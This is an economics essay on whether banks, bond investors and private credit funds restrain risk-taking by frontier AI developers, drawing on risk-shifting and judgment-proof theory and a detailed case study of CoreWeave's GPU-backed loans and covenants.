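# Lenders and debt financing as a check on frontier AI developers' risk

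## What lenders gain and lose from a borrower's risk

Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, need chips and data centers that cost more than most of them earn. Developers and the cloud companies that rent them computing capacity increasingly borrow the money from banks, bond investors and private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies). A loan contract gives lenders rights over the borrower, which they have a motive to use because a borrower that fails may not repay. Lenders also gain little when a borrower takes risks, because they collect only the agreed interest even if the developer multiplies in value and its shareholders grow rich. This suggests that lenders will prefer caution where shareholders prefer risk, and might restrain a developer whose systems could do serious harm. How far that holds depends on which of a developer's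 risks cost a lender money.

AI and data center borrowing is large. Hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, more than four times their five-year average, according to *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The note also reports $182 billion of data center debt for that year, nearly double the year before, and at least $200 billion of new AI borrowing, a figure analysts think is too low because many deals are private. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* reports $157 billion of public bonds from all US technology companies in the first nine months of 2025. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some debt twice. For 2026, an article on Mondaq, a site that carries commentary from professional firms, reports that the five largest hyperscalers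 issued more bonds in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. It also cites a JPMorgan projection of roughly $300 billion a year in AI and data center financing over the next five years. Cloud companies and data center owners owe much of this debt, and AI developers help support it through their payments as tenants and customers.

### How debt and equity divide a company's value

Suppose a company is worth V and owes D when its loan falls due. Lenders receive the smaller of the two, min(V, D). Shareholders receive whatever remains, max(V − D, 0), and because they have limited liability, they never have to cover a shortfall. If the debt is 100, lenders get 100 whether the company is worth 101 or 10,000. If it is worth less than 100, they lose the difference.

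Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, used this split to price risky loans. He later explained the idea in an interview with Mitchell (2004), in *Model Mind*. Shareholders of an indebted company hold the equivalent of a call option, which is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. They can pay off the debt and keep the company, or walk away and leave it to the lenders. An option gains value when the underlying asset becomes more volatile, because its holder receives the larger gains but doesn't bear the larger losses.

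Merton described a risky loan as a risk-free loan minus a guarantee. In this view, a company's lender also insures the company's assets, and the interest above the risk-free rate is the premium. On a fixed-rate loan, the lender agrees to that premium at the start, but the borrower can change the risk afterwards.

### Risk shifting

Shareholders gain from riskier choices whose losses fall partly on lenders, a problem economists call risk shifting. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, illustrated it with an entrepreneur who puts in $10,000 and asks to borrow $100 million. They argued that nobody would lend on those terms because the entrepreneur, like someone playing poker on borrowed money, would chase enormous payoffs at terrible odds and leave the lenders with most of the losses.

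In Jensen and Meckling's model, the owner sells debt and then chooses between two projects that have the same cost and expected value, but one is more volatile. The owner picks the volatile one, which moves value from lenders to shareholders without creating any. Jensen and Meckling then showed that the owner may pick the volatile project even when it is worth less overall.

For example, an AI developer might owe $100 million. Under a cautious plan, with long testing before release, the company would certainly be worth $150 million. Under a fast plan, it would have an 80% chance of being worth $170 million and a 20% chance of being worth $20 million.

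| Plan | Company's expected value | Lenders' share | Shareholders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Fast | 140 | 84 | 56 |

The fast plan lowers the company's value by 10 on average, but shareholders still gain 6 because lenders lose 16. This matches Jensen and Meckling's equation, in which the shareholders' gain equals the lenders' loss minus the fall in the company's value (16 − 10 = 6). In this case lenders want the careful plan, as expected, and so would anyone who cared only about the company's total value.

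Lenders who expect the borrower to choose the fast plan will charge more. If they need 100 back on average, they will ask for a repayment of 120, since 80% of 120 plus 20% of 20 is 100. Shareholders then expect 40 from the fast plan and 30 from the cautious one, so they still choose the fast plan, and by a wider margin than before. The higher interest rate compensates the lender without slowing the borrower. It also hurts the shareholders, who could have had 50 if the lenders had believed a promise of caution. Shareholders would therefore give up as much as 10 to make that promise binding, which is the economic case for covenants, the promises in a loan agreement to do, avoid or maintain something.

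Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could protect lenders completely. These promises would have to cover most of how the business operates, including how risky its projects may be, and management makes new decisions all the time, so lenders would nearly have to run the company themselves. The difficulty looks worse for an AI developer than for most firms, since a lender would need to know in advance which tests, security measures and releases matter.

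Jensen and Meckling quote the economists Fama and Miller, who thought the conflict between shareholders and lenders was probably unimportant in practice because an investment worth more than its cost usually makes shares more valuable and debts safer. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question, and that in their own example, shareholders gained from a project that lowered the firm's total value.

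Debt can also discourage spending on safeguards. Jensen and Meckling credit the economist Stewart Myers with observing that indebted firms will pass up profitable projects whose benefits would go to lenders. Suppose the developer on the fast plan could spend 5 on safeguards that raise the company's value in the bad outcome from 20 to 60. The expected benefit is 20% of 40, or 8, so the safeguards are worth buying. But shareholders would pay the 5, and lenders would collect the whole 8 because 60 is still less than the debt. Shareholders will decline unless the lenders pay for the safeguards or insist on them.

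Good collateral changes this result. Suppose the loan is secured on AI chips, and another tenant would take them over for 90 if the developer failed. Lenders would then recover 90 in the bad outcome instead of 20, so their expected loss on the fast plan falls from 16 to 2, and they need a repayment of only 102.5 to break even. The fast plan is now also worth more to investors as a group than the cautious plan, at 154 against 150, because failure no longer wastes the chips. Shareholders who borrow at 102.5 and go fast expect 54, more than the 50 they could earn by promising caution and borrowing at 100. They therefore have no reason to offer lenders a covenant against speed, and lenders have little reason to ask for one.

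A lender that takes chips as collateral depends on the rental market for them, so only some AI accidents threaten it. If one developer's product fails and its rivals still want the hardware, the collateral holds its value. If an accident leads governments to halt training everywhere, or demand for AI collapses, the lender may find no one else to rent the chips. Quinn Emanuel warns that purpose-built AI data centers could become stranded assets if demand for AI computing shrinks, and that the chips depreciate quickly.

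### When lenders and shareholders both want the release

The fast plan is dangerous to investors. But an AI catastrophe of the kind safety researchers worry about may be so rare, and fall so heavily on outsiders, that it barely affects a loan's expected return.

Suppose the debt is still 100 and the developer has found a possible safety problem in a finished system. It could take a safety pause, which means stopping or delaying training or release because of such a concern. If it pauses, it will lose customers and the company will be worth 95 for certain. If it releases the system, there is a 99.9% chance that the company will be worth 150 and a 0.1% chance that it will be worth nothing and people outside it will suffer harm of 100,000.

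| Choice | Lenders | Shareholders | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Release | 99.9 | 49.95 | 100 |

Lenders and shareholders both favor release. Together they gain 54.85 from it, at an expected cost of 100 to everyone else. The lenders are as cautious here as in the earlier example, since release gives them the highest chance of getting their 100 back.

Raising the possible harm from 100,000 to 100 million would change nothing in the investors' columns. Raising the chance of disaster would change the lenders' preference for release only once that chance passed 5%, by which point the expected harm to outsiders would be 5,000, even with the possible harm at 100,000. The lenders' preference also depends on how much the company is worth during a pause. If it were worth 120, lenders would get their full 100 by waiting and 99.9 by releasing, so they would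 favor the pause by only 0.1, while shareholders would still prefer release by almost 30. With so little to gain, lenders might not be willing to pay much for a pause.

A steady financial return is therefore different from a low risk of catastrophe, and lenders seek the steady return. The two go together when the events that would ruin the borrower would also hurt the public, but not when a careful choice threatens repayment or when the harm far exceeds anything the investors could lose.

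### The judgment-proof problem

Liability law is meant to close the gap between private loss and public harm by making whoever causes an accident pay for it, but it works imperfectly on a company that cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. A party is judgment-proof if the harm it causes exceeds its assets. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings a $100,000 liability exactly like one that brings a $30,000 liability. Shavell's industrial example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

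In the model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. An injurer with assets y smaller than L can lose only y, so if it is indifferent to risk it minimizes x + p(x)y and takes too little care. If its assets are small enough, it takes none. Shavell found that such injurers take too little care in a dangerous activity and also enter it too often, and both distortions apply to AI developers. A negligence rule strengthens the incentive to take care, because an injurer pays nothing if its care meets the legal standard, but an injurer with few enough assets will still act negligently.

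The release example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose further testing would cost 1 and cut the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. On average, outsiders would gain 50, lenders 0.05 and shareholders 0.025. Lenders and shareholders together would gain only 0.075, so neither would pay for the test. A lender who could demand it would have hardly more reason to do so than a shareholder.

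That example assumes that victims' claims don't change the investors' payoffs. This is reasonable if the disaster wipes out the company anyway, because victims then have nothing to collect. In milder accidents, the claims and the order in which creditors get paid both matter. Suppose a company worth 150 with debts of 100 causes harm of 60, so that claims total 160 against assets of 150. A lender with security over all the assets generally ranks ahead of accident victims, so it collects its 100 and the victims get 50. If the law ranked the victims first, they would collect their 60 and the lender would get 90, a loss of 10. Shareholders lose everything either way. Ranking ahead of victims therefore removes the lender's reason to worry about an accident of this size.

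Lenders' ranking hardly matters in the catastrophe, because even if they stood last in line, they could lose only their 100. Their preference would change if the law made them pay victims out of their own money. In the release example, lenders gain 4.9 by favoring release over the pause, so an expected liability above 4.9 would turn them against it. To reach that level, they would have to owe more than 4,900, or 49 times the loan, if the disaster happened. Shavell lists this kind of extended liability among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem, provided that the additional party has assets of its own at stake and can control what the injurer does. Lenders to AI developers often meet the first condition, but it is much less clear whether they meet the second. Lenders might also respond to the liability by charging more, which would leave the borrower with less of its own to lose.

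Shavell's other remedies are compulsory liability insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. The effect of insurance, like that of lending, depends on whether the provider can observe how careful the company is. An insurer that can do so can tie the premium to the company's conduct and restore its incentive to take care, but otherwise full coverage may make the company less careful than it was with its own assets at risk.

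Which AI developers are judgment-proof? Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 paper, tested them against a liability of $20 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. He chose $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company, so the figure is a ceiling on insurance and not an estimate of how much harm an AI system could do. The company data behind his answers date from about mid-2025, and some from earlier:

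- Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay. Each had annual revenue in the hundreds of billions and a market value in the trillions.
- Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Most of their value lay in software, reputation and staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Trout put Anthropic in this group, at a valuation of about $60 billion, but thought it the likeliest of them to raise the money from investors.
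- OpenAI was uncertain. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but one report put its 2024 loss at $5 billion, and after a $20 billion judgment its backers might either put in more money or try to get out.
- xAI looked better able to pay than its revenue suggested, because it controlled a large supercomputer and had the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune Trout put at $374 billion.

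The figures are too old to show who could pay today, and Trout expected the startups to end up "very judgment-proof or not at all". The xAI entry relies on Musk's fortune, but limited liability means that victims could get that money only if he chose to contribute it or a court disregarded the company's separate legal status. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries similarly depend on investors deciding to rescue a company after it has done $20 billion of damage.

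Trout concluded that competition for market share, underinvestment in shared safety research and founders' overconfidence distorted the industry more than judgment-proofness did. That seems fair for the largest companies if the harm is $20 billion, but it applies less to harm in the trillions, against which every company on his list would be judgment-proof. He also reports an opposing argument that precautions become cheaper for a company close to insolvency, because part of the money it spends on them would otherwise have gone to victims. This effect shrinks as accidents become rarer, so it offers little reassurance about catastrophes.

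### Which company the lender depends on

Many loans for AI infrastructure go to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) rather than to the developer. An SPV is a separate company set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. In the usual arrangement, according to Quinn Emanuel, a technology company and a private credit fund create an SPV together, the SPV borrows from institutions to build or buy a data center, and the technology company leases it. Lawyers try to make the SPV "bankruptcy remote", so that if the technology company fails, its other creditors cannot reach the data center.

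Some lenders have recourse, the right to be repaid by the parent company as well as from the pledged assets. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* describes limited-recourse construction loans to single projects as the central design in the sector. Developers with several projects may also borrow through a holding company that owns the projects. The holding company's lender usually has a claim on its shares in the projects but not on the buildings, so the project lenders get paid first.

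Meta financed its Hyperion data center in Louisiana through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the SPV, and Meta owns 20%. The SPV raised more than $27 billion of debt in October 2025 and leases the site to Meta. Meta also promised to pay investors if it leaves and the property has fallen below a set value, which restores part of the recourse to Meta that investors lost under the SPV structure.

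A lender's risk depends on how the loan is arranged. A lender with full recourse to an AI developer loses money if the developer is ruined, whatever the cause. A lender to an SPV that owns a building and leases it to the developer loses money if the developer stops paying rent and no other tenant will pay as much. People harmed by the developer's AI system can generally make claims against the developer but not against the SPV, so an accident affects the SPV's lenders only through the rent. A safety pause affects them in the same way if it leaves the developer short of money.

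### What borrowers promise

Covenants come in several types, and the differences decide which of a developer's choices a lender ever gets to discuss.

A maintenance covenant requires the borrower to keep some financial measure within set limits, such as a minimum cash balance or a maximum ratio of debt to earnings, at every test date. The borrower can breach it without taking any action if business goes badly. White & Case notes that project finance loans typically include ongoing financial covenants. Real estate loans often have cash-flow sweeps, which divert surplus cash to the lender, and data center deals now combine both features.

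An incurrence covenant requires the borrower to meet a test only when it wants to take certain steps, such as borrowing more, paying a dividend or selling a major asset. A borrower in decline does not breach the covenant if it takes none of these steps.

An information covenant requires the borrower to send the lender accounts, forecasts and notice of important events. The law firm ArentFox Schiff lists periodic reporting among the usual protections for holding company lenders, along with approval rights over changes to key project contracts. A duty to report serious incidents could be drafted to cover AI safety incidents.

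A use-of-proceeds covenant limits what the borrower may spend the loan on, for example only chips for one named data center. It could in principle exclude a use that the lender considered dangerous. But it controls only the loan, so a company with other money can often pay for the excluded use anyway.

A compliance-with-law covenant is a borrower's promise to obey the laws that apply to its business, usually with an exception for minor breaches. Of the standard covenants, it is probably the most relevant to AI safety, because a developer that violated a safety statute might also put its loan at risk. However, it adds a penalty only where legislators have already created a duty.

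Breaking a covenant can lead to an event of default, which entitles lenders to demand early repayment or seize collateral. A default may be technical, meaning the borrower has missed no payment. Lenders often prefer to grant a waiver, an agreement to overlook the breach, and may ask for a fee or tighter terms in return.

Under these promises, a safety pause counts the same as any other fall in revenue. If a developer delays a release, its cash may drop towards the minimum in a maintenance covenant, which gives it a reason to release, or at least to ask the lenders' permission to wait. Lenders could solve this by adding an exception for safety pauses, but they would lose an early warning of trouble, and the reduction in harm would mostly benefit other people.

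### Four ways a lender could affect safety

Lenders have four means of influencing safety-relevant behavior, that is, decisions about testing, security, containment, release and pausing.

The most obvious way for lenders to discourage risk is to charge more interest when they believe a developer's conduct makes default more likely. The developer can then reduce its borrowing costs by behaving better. For catastrophic risk, however, the extra interest is tiny. An added 0.1% chance each year that a loan becomes worthless justifies about 0.1 percentage points of interest. If the lender holds chips as collateral that would still be worth 90% of the loan to someone else, that falls to about 0.01 points. By comparison, the Hyperion notes paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to ArentFox Schiff. A developer would have trouble noticing the charge for catastrophic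 risk in its interest bill, and a lender would have trouble estimating it.

Covenants can act more directly, since a promise to complete a particular test before release would bind the developer whatever the interest rate. But lenders must want this promise and be able to tell whether the developer has kept it. The release example suggests that they may not want it, and Jensen and Meckling's point about management explains why they would struggle to write it.

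Lenders can also refuse new credit. This is probably a stronger check than it sounds, because many borrowers in the sector must borrow repeatedly. Quinn Emanuel describes the usual construction loan for a data center as lasting two to five years, after which the borrower has to replace it with longer-term debt. A developer that spends more than it earns depends on lenders and investors every year. But refusal works only if other lenders also refuse, and private credit funds compete partly by accepting risks that banks avoid. Refusal is also imprecise, because a lender that declines to finance a company can seldom choose which of its projects gets less money.

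Lenders gain the most power after a default, when they can demand repayment, take the collateral or set conditions for holding off on these steps. Jensen and Meckling noted in a footnote that lenders with enough control might make a company take too little risk, protecting themselves at the shareholders' expense. By "too little" they meant less than would be best for the investors as a group, so the public might welcome the caution where the risk falls on outsiders. But lenders who take control of a company worth less than its debts also collect most of any recovery in its value, which gives them a shareholder's reason to gamble. In the release example, pausing leaves the developer worth 95 against debts of 100, so the lenders would rather release the system. Lenders whose only security is chips in an SPV have less power. They can repossess the chips and rent them to another developer, but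 the company that built the system still decides whether to release it.

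## CoreWeave: loans secured on AI chips

CoreWeave buys AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, and rents them to developers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and has paid for its growth mainly with borrowed money. At the end of September 2026 it owed $47.5 billion, according to *הימורים על פשיטת רגל* ("Bets on bankruptcy"), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

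CoreWeave's business is renting out chips, so its lenders can affect a developer's decisions about testing or release only through the developer's rental contracts with CoreWeave. Many of these contracts, and many of CoreWeave's loan agreements, are public because the company has to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), though it may redact details that would help competitors.

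### How the loan works

A GPU-backed loan is secured on AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) and usually also on a customer's contract to rent them. CoreWeave's GPU-backed loans are delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which it draws in stages and numbers in sequence. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0, dated May 15, shows how one of these loans is structured.

CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, a special purpose vehicle (SPV), may borrow up to $3.1 billion. CoreWeave transferred customer contracts to the SPV and redacted the customers' names. The SPV spends the loan on chips and related equipment and puts some of it into a reserve account. Lenders get the first claim on the shares in the SPV and on almost everything it owns, including its bank accounts and the customer contracts. If the SPV defaults, they can take over chips that already have a paying customer, which are worth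 more than used chips in a warehouse.

The SPV draws the money on a timetable that CoreWeave designed to follow the installation of the chips. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, the company can draw on DDTL 4.0, for example, until June 2027 and pays 0.5% a year on the undrawn part. Each draw lets the lenders check that the SPV has kept its promises. But they agree on the conditions when they sign the loan, so they can't refuse a later draw merely because they dislike what a customer is doing.

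Customers pay their rent into an account pledged to the lenders. The money services the loan first, and only the surplus can go to CoreWeave, an order of payment called a waterfall. The cash trap stops even the surplus from leaving. In DDTL 5.0, it takes effect when a material breach of a customer contract gives either the customer or the SPV the right to terminate it, even if neither does so and the loan is not in default. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, from the investor newsletter tscsw, made the same point about the similar clause in DDTL 4.0. The trap therefore protects lenders before a termination or default, at the expense of CoreWeave's shareholders.

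The newer loans require monthly repayments on a schedule fixed at signing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the clauses of all seven DDTLs in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and noted that CoreWeave leaves the repayment percentages out of the public copies. If CoreWeave repays DDTL 5.0 early, it owes a premium of 2% in the second year and 1% in the third, and usually more in the first, so refinancing to escape the lenders' terms is expensive.

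Finally, CoreWeave guarantees most of the loans, which gives those lenders recourse to CoreWeave itself.

### Six loans compared

Credit ratings of BBB- (Baa3 on Moody's scale) or higher are investment grade, and lower ratings are junk. All three main agencies rate CoreWeave itself as junk. But DDTL 4.0 received investment-grade ratings of A3 from Moody's and A (low) from DBRS, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised on the loan.

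The table draws on Cape Fear Advisors' comparison and on CoreWeave's announcements about DDTL 3.0 (2025) and DDTL 5.5. The coverage figure for DDTL 5.5 comes from The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The ratings for DDTL 5.0 come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a weaker source than the others. The margin is the number of percentage points the borrower pays above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate.

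| Loan | Rating | Margin | Share of equipment cost financed | CoreWeave's guarantee | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 2.0 | — | up to 13.00 | 60% or 90% | Yes | 1.40 |
| DDTL 2.1 | — | — | 75% or 90% | Yes | 1.40 |
| DDTL 3.0 | — | 4.00 | — | For one of two borrowers | 1.40 |
| DDTL 4.0 | A3 / A (low) | 2.25 | 90% | Only for specified "bad acts" | 1.15 |
| DDTL 5.0 | Ba2 / BB+ | 4.50 | — | Yes | 1.35 |
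| DDTL 5.5 | Ba2 / BB+ | 5.50 | 70% | Yes | 1.35 |

DDTL 4.0 has the lowest margin, although CoreWeave provides only a very limited guarantee. The likely reason is that Meta is the customer. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the loan. On DDTL 5.5, the customer contracts can end before the loan does, so lenders also depend on CoreWeave finding new customers. They charge a higher margin for the risk that those payments will stop, and require CoreWeave to fund 30% of the equipment cost from other sources.

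### The coverage test

The last column of the table gives the minimum debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available divided by the principal and interest due. In DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, the ratio helps set the size of each repayment. The SPV must repay enough to keep the cash projected from its contracts at no less than 1.40 times the remaining debt service, and to keep the loan below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost.

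If the contracts are expected to bring in 140, they can support debt service of 100 (140 divided by 1.40). If a contract shrinks and the expected cash falls to 120, they can support only 85.7, and the SPV must pay down enough of the loan to remove the other 14.3. The lenders therefore get money back while the SPV can still afford to pay, since 120 would have covered the original 100.

The newer loans instead require the SPV to keep the ratio above a minimum while it repays on the fixed schedule. If debt service is 100, a fall in cash from 140 to 120 would fail a test set at 1.40 or 1.35 but pass DDTL 4.0's test, which is set at 1.15. These tests also start late. DDTL 3.0's first test comes after October 1, 2027, according to the *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), which CoreWeave and its lenders signed at the end of 2025.

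Until then, DDTL 3.0 relies on a "contract realization ratio". The SPV's bills and receipts under its OpenAI contract, plus any money CoreWeave puts in, must reach 85% of the projected amount over three months. Suppose the projection is 100 a month and the SPV loses one month of service. It bills 200 but needs 255 (85% of 300), so CoreWeave has to contribute 55. CoreWeave could contribute without limit until October 28, 2026, but since then it can contribute in at most three consecutive months out of any four.

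The formula compares bills from months 1 to 3 with cash projected for months 13 to 15, apparently because OpenAI has about a year to pay. Because the formula counts bills, the SPV can pass the test well before OpenAI pays.

### What the covenants cover

CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025), which covers DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, has a long list of covenants. Together with the terms of the later loans, they fall into four groups:

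- Solvency covenants include the coverage tests and limits on new debt, payments to shareholders and mergers. DDTL 3.0 also has a minimum liquidity requirement, set at $100 million until August 2027. Missed payments, bankruptcy and default on certain other debts are all events of default.
- Collateral covenants deal with insurance, warranties, serial numbers, access to the equipment and changes to customer contracts. In DDTL 4.0 and 5.0, a change of control and "certain adverse events" affecting important contracts can put the loan in default, as CoreWeave told investors about DDTL 5.0.
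- Legal covenants require compliance with the law in general and with rules on the environment, corruption, money laundering, sanctions and data protection.
- Covenants that might touch the use of the chips have the headings "Use of Proceeds", "Business of the Borrower" and "GPU Clusters". The last comes right before serial numbers in the agreement, so it probably concerns hardware.

None of the headings refers to a customer's AI systems, how it tests them or when it releases them. The promise to obey the law, which looked like the most useful standard covenant for AI safety, normally binds the borrower rather than its customers. If OpenAI broke a safety law while using rented chips, CoreWeave's SPV would not necessarily have breached that covenant.

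In its rental contract with CoreWeave, the *Master Services Agreement* signed in May 2025, OpenAI promises to obey the law and CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. But CoreWeave gave up the right to terminate the contract over unlawful use or violations of that policy. Its only remedy is to have OpenAI cover claims that others bring against CoreWeave. CoreWeave also may not look at OpenAI's data on the rented machines unless the law requires it.

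OpenAI must tell CoreWeave within 72 hours about a security incident that affects CoreWeave's systems or confidential information. This could cover an AI system that broke out of its own environment into CoreWeave's systems, but not a dangerous test result or an accident elsewhere. Shavell's case for making a second party liable depends on that party's ability to control the risky activity. CoreWeave signed away most of the control it might have had, and its lenders are one step further removed from OpenAI.

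### What happens if OpenAI pauses

DDTL 3.0 pays for equipment that serves OpenAI. According to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the loan's cash trap names OpenAI and is triggered by a material breach that gives a right to terminate. CoreWeave secured the loan on an OpenAI agreement dated March 7, 2025, whose terms may differ from those of the May agreement. The answers below assume the two agreements have the same terms.

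If OpenAI stopped a training run for safety reasons and left the chips idle, it would not breach the contract, because it has a right to use the chips but no general duty to do so. As long as OpenAI kept paying, the loan's cash trap would not be triggered and the lenders would get their money. CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as take-or-pay, meaning that customers pay for capacity whether or not they use it.

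These fees raise the amount of cash OpenAI needs to get through a pause, and a developer without much cash may not be able to wait. They don't change whether pausing is more profitable than carrying on, because OpenAI owes them either way.

If a pause left OpenAI unable to pay, CoreWeave could terminate the contract once undisputed fees had gone unpaid for a set period, whose length CoreWeave redacted. OpenAI must also warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months. CoreWeave could then look for another customer. Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's excess capacity through April 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. This agreement is a backstop, a third party's promise to pay if the customer does not.

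A government order could hurt the lenders more. If a court or regulator required CoreWeave to cut off service, CoreWeave could comply without breaching the contract, so complying would not trigger the trap. But OpenAI would not have to pay for the lost service unless the order resulted solely from OpenAI's own breach of the agreement. A halt that applied to every developer would therefore stop OpenAI's payments, whereas an order caused only by OpenAI's lawbreaking might not.

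If a government action caused a 30-day interruption, OpenAI could also end the affected order and recover its unused prepayments. This right comes from a different clause than the one for breaches, so it would not trigger a trap worded like DDTL 5.0's. The lenders would still be worse off, because the SPV would earn less and could fail the contract realization test.

If the government ordered OpenAI to stop training but left CoreWeave free to supply the chips, little would probably change for the lenders. Government action does not excuse either company from payments it owes, and CoreWeave would still be providing the service. OpenAI might dispute that it had to pay if the order made the chips useless to it.

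So this loan gives lenders a reason to oppose a general halt ordered by the government, but not a pause that OpenAI can afford.

OpenAI and CoreWeave could agree to suspend the fees during a safety pause, but the lenders would have a say. Under CoreWeave's amendment to DDTL 3.0, the SPV may not change an important project contract in a way that is material and adverse to the lenders, and suspending the fees would almost certainly count as adverse. Other changes that matter to the lenders require the consent of an arranging bank, Morgan Stanley or Japan's MUFG, that still holds enough of the loan. Under DDTL 2.1, changes to certain customer contracts cannot reduce the scheduled repayments unless the lenders agree, so CoreWeave would have to find the missing money elsewhere. The loan agreements never mention a safety pause, but the debt makes it harder for the two companies to plan for one.

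CoreWeave redacted another condition of DDTL 3.0. Before each draw, the SPV has to certify something about a "Terms & Conditions" section in an amendment to the OpenAI order. The same loan amendment required monthly construction updates from December 2025 to May 2026, so the redacted condition may well concern late delivery. It could instead concern how OpenAI uses the chips, though nothing else in the loan suggests this.

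### The technical defaults of 2024

In May 2024, CoreWeave agreed to a loan facility of about $7.6 billion, called DDTL 2.0, with lenders led by the investment firm Blackstone. It had technical defaults on the loan that year. On December 31, the lenders waived the defaults and changed the loan's terms in a "Limited Waiver and Second Amendment".

The waiver's title does not show which promises CoreWeave broke. The next change to the loan, CoreWeave's *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in February 2025, set deadlines for foreign subsidiaries that held equipment. The defaults may therefore have involved equipment held by companies outside the lenders' security, but this is only an inference.

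The lenders did not call in the whole loan, which CoreWeave was still repaying in 2026. In September 2025 they agreed to add a new loan, DDTL 2.1, to the same agreement, and CoreWeave owed $3 billion on it by June 2026. CoreWeave also continued to build abroad. Canadian subsidiaries guarantee the DDTL 5.0 loan and pledge their assets to the lenders. If the 2024 breaches were about foreign equipment, the lenders' main achievement was to gain a claim on such equipment. There is little sign that they slowed CoreWeave's growth, and doing so might have cost them interest on new loans.

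### The bond distress of 2026

Besides the DDTLs, CoreWeave sells unsecured bonds, whose holders rely on the parent company's general ability to pay. These bonds fell to distressed prices in October 2026, as investors grew warier of AI borrowers generally. Some yields reached 15% to 16%, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report.

The price of a credit default swap on CoreWeave's debt, a contract that insures against default, rose to about 1,200 basis points, so insuring $10 million of the debt costs $1.2 million a year. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money after a default, this price implies a default risk of about 20% a year, or roughly two-thirds over five years. The Daily Upside reported an implied chance of 60%. The real chance is probably lower than the price implies, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for bearing the risk.

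Investors had reasons to worry. Globes reported that CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, but its operating profit of $207 million was well below its net interest cost of $846 million. During the same quarter, the debt principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion.

On November 10, CoreWeave told investors that it did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". Cape Fear Advisors calculated that unsecured debt had supplied $14.5 billion of the $25.9 billion net increase in CoreWeave's borrowing during the first nine months of 2026. The company planned to rely instead on loans for particular deals, credit from equipment suppliers, its own cash flow and prepayments from customers. It expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

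This changed how CoreWeave raised money and may have slowed its building. CoreWeave forecast capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026. It had already spent $30.65 billion by the end of September, including $14.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. That leaves $6.35 billion to $8.35 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly half the third quarter's amount. Spending on chips and buildings is uneven, so delivery dates may explain the expected drop as much as the cost of credit does.

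In late November, the DDTLs still traded at around their full value, even though one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded 18% and swaps implied a more than 70% chance that the company would default within five years. Investors evidently believed that the chips and customer contracts would protect them. Lenders who believe this have little financial reason to press CoreWeave to be cautious, even if the company looks likely to fail.

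Soon afterwards, banks offered investors another loan, for $4.3 billion, secured on chips for Meta at a data center in Georgia. Investors had until December 3 to place orders, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. The proposed margin was 3.25 percentage points, a point more than on DDTL 4.0 in March, and the banks offered the loan slightly below face value. The loan would still cost CoreWeave far less than the 16.7% yield on its bonds due in 2032. CoreWeave had expected the loan to cover more than 90% of the related spending, so the distress had not stopped it from building for Meta.

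With unsecured borrowing so expensive, CoreWeave has more reason to choose projects that lenders will finance almost completely. Cape Fear Advisors noted that DDTL 2.1 finances 90% of equipment costs for one class of contract and 75% for another. Reports identified the first class with Microsoft and the second with OpenAI. On $10 billion of equipment, CoreWeave would have to provide $1 billion itself for the first class and $2.5 billion for the second. Lenders can therefore influence which AI developers get chips, but they favor those most likely to pay, so a rich developer with poor safety practices would get better terms than a careful one with weak finances.

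## Oracle and OpenAI: borrowing on one customer's promise to pay

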